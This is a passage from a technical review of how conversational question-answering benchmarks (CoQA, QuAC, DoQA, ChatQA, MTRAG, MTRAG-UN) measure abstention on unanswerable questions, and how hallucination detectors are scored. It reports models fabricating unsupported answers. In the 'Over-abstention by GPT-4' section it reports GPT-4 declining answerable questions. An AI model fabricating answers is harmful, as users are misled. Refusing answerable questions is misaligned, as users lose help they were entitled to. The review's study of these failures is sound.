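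In *Multi-Type Conversational Question-Answer Generation with Closed-ended and Unanswerable Questions*, Hwang, Kim and Lee (2022) trained the language model T5 on CoQA and tested it on children's stories, literature, news and exam texts. Its F1 averaged 82.6 across the four domains but was 0.0 on unanswerable questions. They also trained T5 on artificial conversations with added unanswerable questions. That version averaged 77.2 overall and scored 13.3 on the unanswerable questions. A ranking by overall score would put the CoQA version 5.4 points ahead, even though it failed completely at abstention.

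Other weaknesses affect the overall score much more. In *Do not let the history haunt you*, Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (2020) gave the SDNet system its own earlier answers instead of the human ones, and its F1 on CoQA fell from 76.0 to 71.6. That loss is more than three times the most a system could lose by never abstaining.

The best score on CoQA is also weak evidence of how well a system abstains. *CoQAR* (Brabant, Lecorvé and Rojas-Barahona, 2022) reports that a system based on RoBERTa had reached 90.7, against 88.8 for humans. The system would still have outscored humans if it had received no credit for unanswerable questions.

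### Three datasets compared

Yatskar's samples contained 230 questions labelled unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0, 73 in QuAC and only 5 in CoQA. The table sorts them into the five types of unanswerable question, with a last row for those that did have an answer.

| Type | CoQA (5 questions) | QuAC (73 questions) | SQuAD 2.0 (230 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity salad | 0 | 5.5% | 21.3% |
| False premise | 0 | 0 | 21.3% |
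| Topic error | 0 | 16.4% | 13.5% |
| Missing information | 3 questions | 71.2% | 16.1% |
| Content negation | 0 | 0 | 16.1% |
| Answerable after all | 2 questions | 6.8% | 10.9% |

Five questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but Yatskar remarks that many of CoQA's "unknown" labels are mistaken. The opposite error, labeling an unanswerable question with an ordinary answer, may be more common. Hwang and colleagues had three volunteers check 100 question-answer pairs from CoQA, and the volunteers judged 4.3% of the questions unanswerable, about three times the official share, though this sample is also small. The passage doesn't support the answers given to such questions, so a system trained on them learns to fabricate.

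Yatskar also tested whether a system trained on one dataset could handle the others, using BiDAF++, the strongest system in the original QuAC paper. The table gives the system's F1 on the three development sets.

| Training data | Tested on CoQA | Tested on QuAC | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 67.6 | 60.6 | 70.5 |
| CoQA only | – | 31.2 | 38.1 |
| QuAC only | 29.1 | – | 25.4 |
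| SQuAD 2.0 only | 41.4 | 34.3 | – |
| CoQA, then the tested dataset | – | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| QuAC, then the tested dataset | 68.0 | – | 69.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, then the tested dataset | 69.2 | 62.6 | – |

Systems trained only on another dataset lost between 26 and 45 points. On SQuAD 2.0, those trained on CoQA and QuAC scored below the roughly 50 points that a program gets by always abstaining.

The system trained on CoQA probably scored low on SQuAD 2.0 partly because it abstained poorly, having seen hardly any unanswerable questions. It could have scored 38 without one correct abstention, by averaging 76 on the answerable half. However, Yatskar does not give separate scores for the two halves, and the low scores also reflect differences in answer length between the datasets. For example, if a system trained on QuAC returns a 15-word span containing the correct 3-word answer, its recall is 1 but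 its precision is 3/15 = 0.2, so its F1 is only 0.33.

Training on another dataset was more useful as preparation for training on the target dataset. For each dataset, starting from a model trained on the better of the other two raised the score by 1.6 to 2.7 points over ordinary training. The only drop was on SQuAD 2.0, where starting from QuAC lowered the score by a point.

### A classifier with too few examples

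Hwang and colleagues measured more directly how well a system can learn from CoQA to recognise unanswerable questions. Their program for generating artificial conversations sometimes produced a question that did not fit its answer, so they needed a classifier to find such questions. The classifier, based on the language model ALBERT, estimates the probability that a given sentence answers a given question, and the program uses it in two steps.

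1. It checks the sentence from which the answer came. If that sentence answers the question, the program keeps the pair.
2. Otherwise, it checks every other sentence in the passage. If one of them answers the question, the program discards the pair, because the question has an answer but not the one attached to it. If none does, the program keeps the question and changes its answer to "unknown".

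Hwang and colleagues trained the classifier on CoQA's Wikipedia conversations, which contain only 286 unanswerable questions. They paired each of these questions with every sentence of its passage, which gave 2,957 examples. They also tried training the classifier first on QNLI, a dataset of standalone questions paired with sentences that may or may not answer them. The table shows the percentage of each kind of question that the classifier recognised in CoQA's development set.

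| Training data | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI only | 74.7 | 87.4 |
| CoQA only | 99.6 | 49.0 |
| QNLI, then CoQA | 98.6 | 76.8 |

When trained only on CoQA, the classifier missed about half of the unanswerable questions. Training it first on QNLI, which contains no conversations, raised its detection rate by 27.8 points and lowered its score on answerable questions by one point.

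Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common unanswerable questions are. This example assumes that these rates hold for 1,000 questions in CoQA's proportions, with 13 unanswerable and 987 answerable.

- The classifier trained on CoQA alone would flag 6 unanswerable questions correctly and 4 answerable ones wrongly.
- With prior training on QNLI, it would flag 10 correctly and 14 wrongly, so most of its abstentions would be mistakes.

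If about 200 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, as in QuAC, the classifier with prior training would correctly flag about 154 of them and wrongly flag about 11 answerable ones. Tuning a system to score well on CoQA therefore favors abstaining very rarely, which would serve curious users badly.

### A test set for hallucination detectors

Researchers found a second use for CoQA once language models could answer most of its questions without special training. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used it to test semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning.

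The method samples several answers, ten per question in the main comparison, and groups two answers together if a smaller language model classifies each as implying the other. It then adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy, −Σ p log p, over the groups. In an example from the paper, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over these three answers is 0.94. Merging the two versions of "Paris" gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33, which reflects the model's low uncertainty about the answer.

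Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a language model with 30 billion parameters, on CoQA's development set. They counted an answer as correct if its Rouge-L score, based on the longest sequence of words it shares with the human answer, exceeded 0.3. By this measure, 82.3% of answers were correct. Semantic entropy predicted the errors with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one 77% of the time.

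Almost all of these errors must have been wrong answers to answerable questions. The model got 17.7% of all questions wrong, but only about 1.3% of all questions were unanswerable. Even if it failed on all of those, they would make up only about 7% of its errors. The scoring may also have counted some correct abstentions as errors. If the human answer is "unknown", the reply "The text doesn't say" scores 0 because the two share no words.

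Kuhn and colleagues wrote about uncertainty and correctness, but later studies use similar scoring to label answers as hallucinations. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) labels an answer as hallucinated if its Rouge-L score is below 0.3 or, under a second criterion, if it doesn't exactly match any human answer. Under the second criterion, "at the start of the 17th century" would count as a hallucination if the human answer was "at the beginning of the 17th century".

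*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) gives an example of these errors. A CoQA question asks, "When were the Secret Archives moved from the rest of the library?" The model answers 2014, the year the library began to put material online, but the archives were separated at the beginning of the 17th century. When prompted to keep analysing its answer, the model eventually gives the correct date, then returns to 2014 on the grounds that going online was a kind of move. The answer is a hallucination both because it is false and because the passage does not support it. But the passage contained the right date, so a correct response required a closer reading rather than abstention.

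Some detectors do measure the link between answer and passage. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, use a model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each word draws on each earlier word. They treat weaker attention as greater distance and compute the shortest total length of links needed to connect every word of the answer to the prompt. A long total suggests that the answer contains material from outside the prompt. On CoQA, this method had an AUROC of 0.89 with Mistral-7B and 0.90 with Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.83 and 0.76 for semantic entropy.

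Other studies discard the passage or the conversation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, present a detector that is given only the question and the answer. They label an answer as hallucinated if a program rates its similarity in meaning to the human answer below 0.5. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.90 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to CoQA questions. Yet one CoQA conversation begins with a question about the colour of a kitten named Cotton, and nobody could verify the answer "white" without the story. The detector probably relies on other cues, such as whether an answer has the right form for the question, but a fabricated answer usually has that form too. *CHORD* (2026) keeps the passage but, to avoid near-duplicates between its training and test data, uses only the first question of each conversation, so no question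 depends on an earlier answer.

A good result on CoQA therefore does not show that a detector would catch fabricated answers to unanswerable questions. Semantic entropy could catch one if a model, asked how old the lighthouse keeper was when she left, answered 45, 58 and 62 on different attempts. But if the model mistook her "nineteen years" of service for her age every time, all ten answers would fall into one group. The entropy would be 0, and the method would rate the fabricated answer as one of the model's most reliable.

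## ChatQA, a test of chat models on QuAC's unanswerable questions

The early systems for CoQA and QuAC learned each task from tens of thousands of examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, tested the model on both datasets without such training. GPT-3 received only an instruction, sometimes with worked examples. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

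| | CoQA | QuAC | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples | 81.5 | 41.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-3, one example | 84.0 | 43.3 | 65.4 |
| GPT-3, several examples | 85.0 | 44.3 | 69.8 |
| Best system trained on the dataset at the time | 90.7 | 74.4 | 93.0 |

GPT-3 came close to human performance on CoQA but did worse on QuAC than some systems from 2018. The GPT-3 paper attributes the gap to the form of the answers. CoQA accepts free text, while QuAC expects answer spans and the structured replies of its teachers. A later result in *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (Alushi, Strich and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. Meta's Llama 3 8B was given the correct passage for every question and scored 83.9 on CoQA and 38.0 on QuAC. The 2026 paper associates high F1 scores with short answers, which are easier to match word for word.

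Poor abstention may also have contributed, but the GPT-3 paper does not report separate scores for unanswerable questions. About a fifth of QuAC's questions are unanswerable, compared with almost none of CoQA's, so a model that never abstained would lose roughly 20 points more on QuAC than on CoQA, which is about half of the 41-point gap. GPT-3 scored 69.8 on SQuAD 2.0, where nearly half of the test questions are unanswerable, so it must have abstained correctly on many of them.

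### Two datasets with enough unanswerable questions

Liu, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *ChatQA*, measured abstention separately. They trained a family of models at Nvidia, also called ChatQA, to answer questions about supplied documents. They compared these models with others on a set of ten conversational datasets they named ChatRAG Bench.

Only two of the ten datasets had enough unanswerable questions for a separate test. One was QuAC, whose validation set has 1,486 unanswerable questions out of 7,354. Liu and colleagues left out CoQA because they found only 13 unanswerable questions in its validation set, far fewer than the 100 or so expected from the official share of 1.3%.

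The other was DoQA, which Campos, Otegi and colleagues (2020) built from threads about cooking, travel and films on the forum network Stack Exchange. It has 10,917 questions in 2,437 dialogues. In each dialogue, one online worker, the "user", saw a paragraph introducing a thread and opened with the thread's title as the first question. Another, the "expert", saw a forum reply of 50 to 250 tokens. The expert either selected an answer span from it, with the option of editing the wording, or marked the question as unanswerable, which produced the response "I don't know".

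In one dialogue, the user asks how to keep chopped onions in the fridge without the smell, and the expert recommends double-bagging them. The user later asks whether this will still work for the four to six onions needed for a large crowd. The expert doesn't know, because the forum reply has no information about quantities. Unanswerable questions like this make up 27.5% of DoQA, a larger share than in QuAC, probably because the users had a practical problem to solve and the forum replies were short.

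Some of DoQA's labels are wrong. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that experts sometimes gave a nonsensical answer when they should have replied "I don't know". For example, when a user asked whether potatoes or carrots with roots were still usable, an expert replied that the green portions of a potato are toxic. The dataset labels these questions answerable, so a model that correctly abstains on them loses marks.

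### The measure

Liu and colleagues calculated two percentages for each dataset.

- U is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model indicates that it cannot answer.
- A is the share of answerable questions on which the model gives any answer at all.

The combined score is (U + A)/2. A model that always answers has U = 0 and A = 100, and one that always abstains has U = 100 and A = 0, so both score 50.

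A does not depend on whether the answer is right. If a user asks when the lighthouse opened, "1934" counts as much as "1871". A high value means only that the model seldom abstains when the question is answerable. Liu and colleagues also calculated A only from questions for which their search program had found the right part of the document.

A program counted a response as an abstention if it contained a phrase such as "cannot find", "does not mention" or "there is no". This method makes some mistakes. It would count the correct answer "There is no entrance fee" as an abstention, as well as "The text does not mention her age, but she was 58", which contains a fabricated answer.

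### The results

The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024. The company Cohere designed Command R+ for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes an answer from documents found by a search. ChatQA-1.0 is based on Llama 2 and ChatQA-1.5 on Llama 3. "8B" and "70B" give the number of parameters in billions. The last column is the average score on all ten datasets.

| Model | QuAC, unanswerable (U) | QuAC, answerable (A) | DoQA, unanswerable (U) | DoQA, answerable (A) | Ten datasets |
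|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.5 | 91.4 | 74.3 | 73.8 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 80.4 | 97.0 | 72.3 | 72.1 | 54.0 |
| ChatQA-1.0-70B | 77.7 | 83.9 | 68.8 | 78.7 | 54.1 |
| Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B | 63.4 | 95.2 | 62.8 | 80.9 | 55.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61.9 | 94.8 | 52.0 | 84.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-70B | 48.3 | 96.9 | 52.2 | 90.0 | 58.3 |
| Command R+ | 41.8 | 97.4 | 46.4 | 86.9 | 50.9 |

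The models differed far more in how often they abstained on QuAC's unanswerable questions than in how often they answered its answerable ones. GPT-4-0613 failed to abstain on about one in six unanswerable questions, and Command R+ failed on more than half.

Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-70B had the best overall score, although it abstained on fewer than half of QuAC's unanswerable questions. This weakness has little effect on the overall score, which averages ordinary answer scores, mostly F1, across ten datasets. Unanswerable questions make up 20.2% of QuAC, 27.4% of DoQA's test set, and almost none of the other eight datasets, so they determine about (20.2 + 27.4)/10 ≈ 4.8% of the average.

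Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-70B correctly abstained on a smaller share of the unanswerable questions than GPT-4-0613, by 35.2 percentage points in QuAC and 22.0 in DoQA. This lowered its average score across all the datasets by about (0.202 × 35.2 + 0.274 × 22.0)/10 ≈ 1.3 points relative to GPT-4-0613. It gained 1.8 points from HybriDial alone, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables and text that was also part of its training data. Even without HybriDial, it had the highest average.

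### False, unsupported or correct

Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores of the two Llama 3 versions to a tendency to answer from what they learned in training when the supplied text has no answer. They report no experiment to test this, but the results for the two sizes are consistent with it. The 70B version, which presumably stores more facts, correctly abstained less often than the 8B version on both datasets.

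If the explanation is right, many of the answers may have been true. QuAC's sections come from Wikipedia, a common source of training data for language models. A model could, for example, name Porky Pig from memory as the star of the Daffy Duck cartoon. Liu and colleagues did not check whether such answers were true, so their results show how often the models failed to abstain but not how often they misinformed the user.

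Many of QuAC's unanswerable questions have answers elsewhere. For *Open-Domain Question Answering Goes Conversational via Question Rewriting* (Anantha, Vakulenko and colleagues, 2020), annotators searched the web for answers to about 80,000 conversational questions, and only 9% remained unanswered. According to *CONQRR* (2021), about 63,000 of the questions came from QuAC conversations. Even if all the unanswered questions came from QuAC, they would make up only 0.09 × 80,000/63,000 ≈ 11% of the QuAC questions, about half the original share of unanswerable questions in QuAC. The comparison is rough, because the selected conversations may not be typical of QuAC.

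The text given to the models may even have supported some of their answers. QuAC's "no answer" label means only that a single section of an article does not answer the question. Liu and colleagues created a test with long documents by adding text from the Wikipedia pages linked to each dialogue, which brought the average document to about 15,000 words. They divided each document into chunks of about 300 words and gave the model the five that seemed most relevant to the question. They do not report checking whether the added text answered any of the questions labelled unanswerable.

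If one of the five chunks names Porky Pig as the star, the answer "Porky Pig" is true and supported, but the test counts it as a failure to abstain. A model that overlooks the chunk and abstains is marked correct. The values of U on QuAC are therefore probably somewhat too low for models that read the extra text well, and nobody has published how many labels are affected.

DoQA is a useful check because its documents were short enough for the models to read whole, and Liu and colleagues did not enlarge them. If outdated labels had caused most of the failures on QuAC, the weaker models should have done much better on DoQA. But Command R+ and Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-70B scored only 4 to 5 points higher, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 10 points lower. The models also ranked in nearly the same order on both datasets. The enlarged documents may have distorted individual scores, but they do not explain why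 some models abstained so much less than others.

### Over-abstention by GPT-4

GPT-4-0613 was the best at abstaining on both datasets, but it also abstained on more than a quarter of DoQA's answerable questions. In one dialogue, about a scene from the television series *Game of Thrones* in which a creature carries a baby to an altar of ice, the user asks how old the child is. The reference answer is "a baby". ChatQA-1.0-70B replied that the child appeared to be a baby, while GPT-4 replied that the text does not give the child's exact age.

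Liu and colleagues call GPT-4's reply "also correct", but their measure counts it as an error. The user did not ask for an exact age, and the text gives a good approximate answer, so the reply is a mild case of over-abstention. A better reply would say that the text doesn't give an exact age but describes the child as a baby.

Abstaining seems more justified in another ChatQA example, which comes from a different dataset. A table lists the gymnasts ranked first to eighth at a world championship, and the reference answer gives eight as the number of participants. GPT-4 replied that the text does not provide the total. The table may not list everyone who competed, so GPT-4's reply may be more accurate than the reference answer.

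Some apparent over-abstention on DoQA may be refusal. Alushi and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B declined to answer some DoQA questions because it could not give legal advice or discuss violence or weapons. The reply "I cannot provide legal advice" contains "cannot provide", one of the phrases Liu and colleagues used to detect abstention, so their measure would count it as a failure if the question was answerable and a success if it was not. They do not report how often this happened.

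### Training on documents with the answer deleted

ChatQA-1.0-70B came fairly close to GPT-4 at abstaining, although it was built on a weaker model. Its training data included examples made to teach it to abstain. Annotators wrote 7,000 dialogues about documents from the internet, playing both the user and the assistant, and marked every part of the document relevant to each question. For some of the questions, Liu and colleagues then deleted the marked text and replaced the answer with a fixed sentence apologizing for not finding the answer in the context.

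The researchers trained versions of the model with different numbers of these examples. They also trained one on dialogues written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, in which a program chose the text to delete.

| Unanswerable training examples | QuAC, U | QuAC, A | DoQA, U | DoQA, A | Ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, human-written | 75.1 | 86.7 | 64.5 | 81.3 | 54.2 |
| 1,500, human-written | 77.7 | 83.9 | 68.8 | 78.7 | 54.1 |
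| 2,000, human-written | 77.6 | 84.1 | 68.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 |
| 2,500, human-written | 73.8 | 83.9 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 53.8 |
| 1,500, synthetic | 55.4 | 90.4 | 45.1 | 88.5 | 54.1 |

Liu and colleagues chose 1,500 examples for the final model. Increasing the number from 1,000 made the model abstain more often on every kind of question, including answerable ones, so the combined score rose by only 0.4 points. With 2,500 examples, the model abstained correctly less often than with 1,500, and Liu and colleagues do not explain why.

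Every version was trained on some unanswerable examples, so the experiment does not directly show how much the first 1,000 helped. The closest comparison is a version trained without any of the 7,000 dialogues. Its F1 was 13.6 points lower on QuAC and 20.3 points lower on DoQA, but only 2.8 points lower on CoQA, where abstention hardly matters. Better abstention was therefore probably a large part of the dialogues' benefit, although they also trained the model to answer in conversation. The version without them was still trained on SQuAD 2.0, but that dataset's unanswerable questions apparently did not make up for the missing dialogues.

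The synthetic data reduced correct abstentions on QuAC by 22 points but left the average over the ten datasets almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference on QuAC to the higher quality of the human annotations. Their program had no markings to follow, so it searched for four-word sequences from the answer. It deleted any chunk that contained more than half of them, and accepted the example only if every remaining chunk contained less than a tenth. Removing whole chunks may leave a document that is obviously about something else, whereas annotators could delete one fact and leave the surrounding text. A model trained on whole-chunk deletions might learn to recognise when a topic is missing but not when a detail is. All the other dialogues also differed between the two versions, so the deletions may not be the only cause.

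Synthetic data is even less reliable when a language model also writes the replies to unanswerable questions. In *Multi-Document Grounded Multi-Turn Synthetic Dialog Generation*, Lee, Gunasekara and colleagues (2024) used the model Mixtral to generate whole dialogues, including some deliberately unanswerable questions. Human judges rated 83.6% of its answers to answerable questions as correct, but only 73.1% of its answers overall. Since 14.8% of the questions were unanswerable, these figures imply that about one in eight replies to unanswerable questions was correct.

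### Later models

No scores appear to have been published for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 on the unanswerable questions in QuAC or DoQA. Alushi and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 27B, a small open model from 2025, on both datasets, but they reported only F1 and the quality of the search. The figures for GPT-4 and its contemporaries therefore show how chat models behaved in 2023 and 2024, and are weak evidence about current ones. More recent tests of unanswerable questions use newly written conversations. In one of them, *MTRAG-UN*, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) found that models still struggled with such questions.

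## MTRAG and MTRAG-UN, conversations over a searched document collection

In QuAC and CoQA, the system receives the passage along with the question. An assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation must first find the passage in a collection that may hold thousands of documents. An answer can therefore be missing either because the collection doesn't contain it or because the search failed to find it.

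Suppose a county archive puts its documents online, including the article on Harrow Point lighthouse, and a user asks how old Ada Marsh was when she left.

- The answer may be absent from the collection. No document records her birth, so no search would help.
- The answer may be present but not retrieved. A parish register gives her year of birth, but the search returns only the lighthouse article, perhaps because the register spells her name differently.

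In both cases, the assistant receives the same article and the user sees that the same information is missing. The reply "I searched the archive and didn't find her age" is true either way, and the user can infer from it that another search might succeed, while "The archive has no record of her age" is true only if the answer isn't in the archive.

Failed searches are a common cause of missing answers. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) cites a study of TyDi QA, a multilingual set of questions about Wikipedia, in which failed searches accounted for 50% to 74% of the questions labelled unanswerable.

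### Checking the search results before answering

Lajewska and Balog (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation*, propose a check after the search and before the system writes an answer. The check predicts whether the top three passages contain at least part of an answer, regardless of why any information is missing.

1. A classifier based on the language model BERT estimates, for each sentence, the probability that it contains part of the answer.
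2. Each passage receives the score of its best sentence.
3. The program averages the three passage scores and treats the question as answerable if the average exceeds 0.25.

If the three best sentences for the question about Marsh's age scored 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the average would be 0.27 and the assistant would answer. The 0.6 might belong to the sentence about her nineteen years of service, so the same sentence can mislead both this check and a system that selects answer spans.

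Lajewska and Balog used questions from TREC CAsT, a series of conversational search tests, for which people had marked the parts of passages that answered each question. For 38 test questions, they combined passages with and without answers into 4,539 sets of three, of which 504 contained no answer. The best version of the check was right on 89.1% of the sets, but always predicting "answerable" would have been right on 88.9%. The paper gives no separate accuracy for the 504 unanswerable sets, so the result is weak evidence that the check can detect them.

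Adding training examples from SQuAD 2.0 raised the classifier's accuracy on single sentences from 75.2% to 77.9% and on single passages from 63.4% to 67.6%, but lowered it on the final decision, made over sets of three passages, from 89.1% to 84.8%. Lajewska and Balog suggest that the classifier learned to overlook answers spread over several sentences or passages because SQuAD's answers are short and each contained in one sentence. The drop could also mean that the classifier predicted "unanswerable" more often, which would lower accuracy because eight sets in nine have an answer. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reached at most 83.9% on the sets when it judged one passage at a time, and it did worse when it read all three together.

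### How people built MTRAG

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) tested whole conversations of this kind. Professional annotators at IBM conversed with a live system that searched one of four collections: Wikipedia articles, forum posts about personal finance, pages from US government websites, and a cloud provider's technical documentation. The system used Elser as its search engine and the language model Mixtral 8x7B to write replies.

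After each question, the annotator checked the retrieved passages, searched for better ones if necessary, and corrected the reply before asking the next question. Annotators changed 92% of the replies. This meant a conversation could continue from a sound answer instead of the system's mistake, and each new question could retrieve new passages.

This produced 110 conversations, which average 7.7 questions each, and 842 tasks. Each task consists of one question and the whole conversation before it, including the corrected replies. Annotators labelled each question answerable, partially answerable or unanswerable. The tests left out the ten tasks that are remarks such as "Thank you". "Unanswerable" means that the annotator found no relevant passage in the collection, though there may have been one.

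Under the guidelines, about a quarter of the questions were supposed to be unanswerable, but no conversation was supposed to have more than two such questions, and most were supposed to have none. Only 55 of the 842 tasks, about 6.5%, were unanswerable.

Searching was much harder after a conversation's opening question. "How old was she when she left?" is a poor search query because it names neither Marsh nor the lighthouse. Katsis and colleagues had a language model rewrite such questions to make sense on their own. Even then, the top five results contained 47% of the relevant passages for later questions, compared with 89% for opening questions.

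### How the models did on MTRAG

To score a reply, a language model first classifies it as an abstention, a partial answer or a full answer. These classifications were over 97% accurate when checked against human judgements. The score then depends on the question's label.

| Question | The reply answers fully or partly | The reply abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable or partially answerable | A quality score from 0 to 1 | 0 |
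| Unanswerable | 0 | 1 |

Three scores measure the quality of a reply. The first measures its overlap with the annotator's corrected reply and the passages. The second is a rating by language models that are also given the corrected reply. The third measures how well the passages support the reply being scored.

The rule could give a helpful abstention a score of 0. For example, the response "The text doesn't give her age, but she tended the lamp from 1871 to about 1890" scores 1 if the classifier labels it an abstention and 0 if it labels it a partial answer.

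In the table, the two quality columns give the language models' rating out of 100. The last column gives the percentage of the 55 unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

| Model | Quality, answerable | Quality, partially answerable | Abstained, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81 | 71 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80 | 72 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 62 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 66 | 20 |
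| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77 | 67 | 11 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 75 | 68 | 0 |
| Command R+ | 74 | 63 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69 | 47 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 47 | 33 |
| Annotators' corrected replies | 96 | 88 | 87 |

No model abstained on even half of the unanswerable questions, and Mixtral 8x22B never did. In this version of the test, models received only the passages that annotators had marked relevant, so for an unanswerable question they received none. Any answers they gave must have come from their training or from earlier in the conversation, although the instructions were to base replies on the documents and to indicate when these held no answer.

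Llama 3.1 70B abstained most often on the unanswerable questions, but it also over-abstained. On 426 tasks with at most two relevant passages, Katsis and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose correctly between answering and abstaining 89% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B 78%. If these tasks include all 55 unanswerable ones, always answering would have been correct 87% of the time. The results would then imply that Llama 3.1 70B abstained on about 17% of the questions with at least a partial answer, and GPT-4o on about 1%.

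### A partially answerable question

In one MTRAG conversation, a user asks where the Marvel character Doctor Strange gets his powers and what he was before, then asks, "how many films does he appear in". The passages date from about 2018 and give no total. They list three Marvel films he appears in (*Doctor Strange*, *Thor: Ragnarok* and *Avengers: Infinity War*), an animated film and a 1978 television film, and mention a sequel due in 2019.

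Declining to answer at all would withhold useful information, while answering only "five" would wrongly suggest that the list is complete. A good reply would be "The documents don't give a total, but they name five films, and he was due to return in another in 2019", followed by the titles.

GPT-4o listed most of these films but added *Doctor Strange in the Multiverse of Madness*, which appears in none of the passages. The film exists, so the addition is true but unsupported. Command R+ listed all five films and the sequel without adding any, but did not mention that the total was missing.

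The annotator rightly begins the reply by stating that they have no exact count. But their list includes *The Amazing Spider-Man*, which in the passage is a comic where Doctor Strange appeared. A model that correctly leaves it out matches this reply slightly less well.

For partially answerable questions, the scoring rule does not require a model to point out that part of the answer is missing. The reply receives the ordinary quality score whether or not it claims to be complete, so any penalty depends on the comparison with the annotator's reply.

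### MTRAG-UN

Rosenthal and colleagues built MTRAG-UN around the kinds of question that had proved difficult in MTRAG. They collected 666 new conversations and took one task from each. They added the websites of several banks and telecoms companies to the four earlier collections, bringing the total to six domains. Annotators had to include at least two unanswerable questions in each conversation. Of the tasks, 28% are unanswerable or partially answerable, compared with 15% in MTRAG.

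The two new collections were the hardest to search. Elser's top five results contained 32% of the relevant passages for banking and 39% for telecoms, against an average of 52% for the other four. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that different companies have very similar pages, for example about checking accounts. A support chatbot could therefore answer from another bank's page, giving an answer that is supported by the retrieved text but wrong for the customer.

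The test covered 13 models with publicly available weights. They were instructed to write "I do not have specific information" if the documents contained no answer. Most models again did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. But DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models abstained often, which Rosenthal and colleagues call a stark improvement on the earlier results, in which no model handled such questions well.

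The improvement was on an easy form of the task, because the models again received no passages when a question was unanswerable. A model could do well by learning to abstain whenever passages were missing. In a real search, it would usually receive several passages on the right topic and have to notice that none contained the answer.

### Underspecified questions

MTRAG-UN also contains underspecified questions, such as one about "the" fast-food chain when the conversation has not made clear which chain is meant. People wrote the questions, and Rosenthal and colleagues added many of them to the end of existing conversations. They collected passages for several possible meanings, so the difficulty is choosing between answers. They describe three good replies, and which one fits depends on how many meanings are plausible.

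| Plausible meanings | Reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three | Answer or describe each, then ask which one the user means | Introduces the astronauts Ellen Ochoa and Kalpana Chawla with a few facts about each |
| About four to eight | List the options without details, then ask | Names four fast-food chains |
| Many | Ask the user directly | "Which modern smart design segment are you talking about?" |

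If a user asks "When did it open?" about Harrow Point, the reply could be "The tower opened in 1871 and the museum in 1962. Which did you mean?" The user may not need to respond, because the reply already gives both dates.

All the models did poorly on these questions, even though the prompt told them to state when they needed clarification. They tended to assume one plausible meaning and answer accordingly. A reply counts as correct only if it asks the user for the missing detail, so "I can't answer because I don't have your location" fails.

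Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026) give examples of their own system's errors in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*. When a user asked whether "this outpatient clinic" offered mental health services to veterans in Minneapolis, the system picked one of several clinics in the passages and answered for it. A user who relied on that answer could go to the wrong place. Another user asked when "the season" of the television series *Grey's Anatomy* began and ended, and the system listed dates for several seasons. That reply is less harmful because the user may find the right season in the list, but the system should have asked which one they meant.

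### SemEval-2026 Task 8

The system of Bondarenko and colleagues was an entry in SemEval-2026 Task 8, a public competition organised by MTRAG's creators. MTRAG served as training data, and the test questions came from MTRAG-UN. As Meng and Ilvovsky (2026), in *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, describe it, the competition had three parts:

- In Task A, systems searched the collection and ranked passages.
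- In Task B, they received the relevant passages and wrote a reply.
- In Task C, they did both.

Task A left out the unanswerable questions, which have no relevant passages. A search program therefore lost no points for returning ten irrelevant passages for every unanswerable question, although such passages can lead a model to fabricate an answer. AILS-NTUA placed first among 38 teams by rewriting each question in five ways, searching with Elser and merging the results. Elser may have had an advantage because annotators had used it to create the data. The runner-up, described in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), also rewrote the latest question before searching, so that it made sense on its own.

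Tasks B and C kept MTRAG's scoring rule, under which a system scores 1 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and 0 for answering it. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three quality scores, so a low score on any one of them made the final score low. Underspecified questions did not count towards the ranking.

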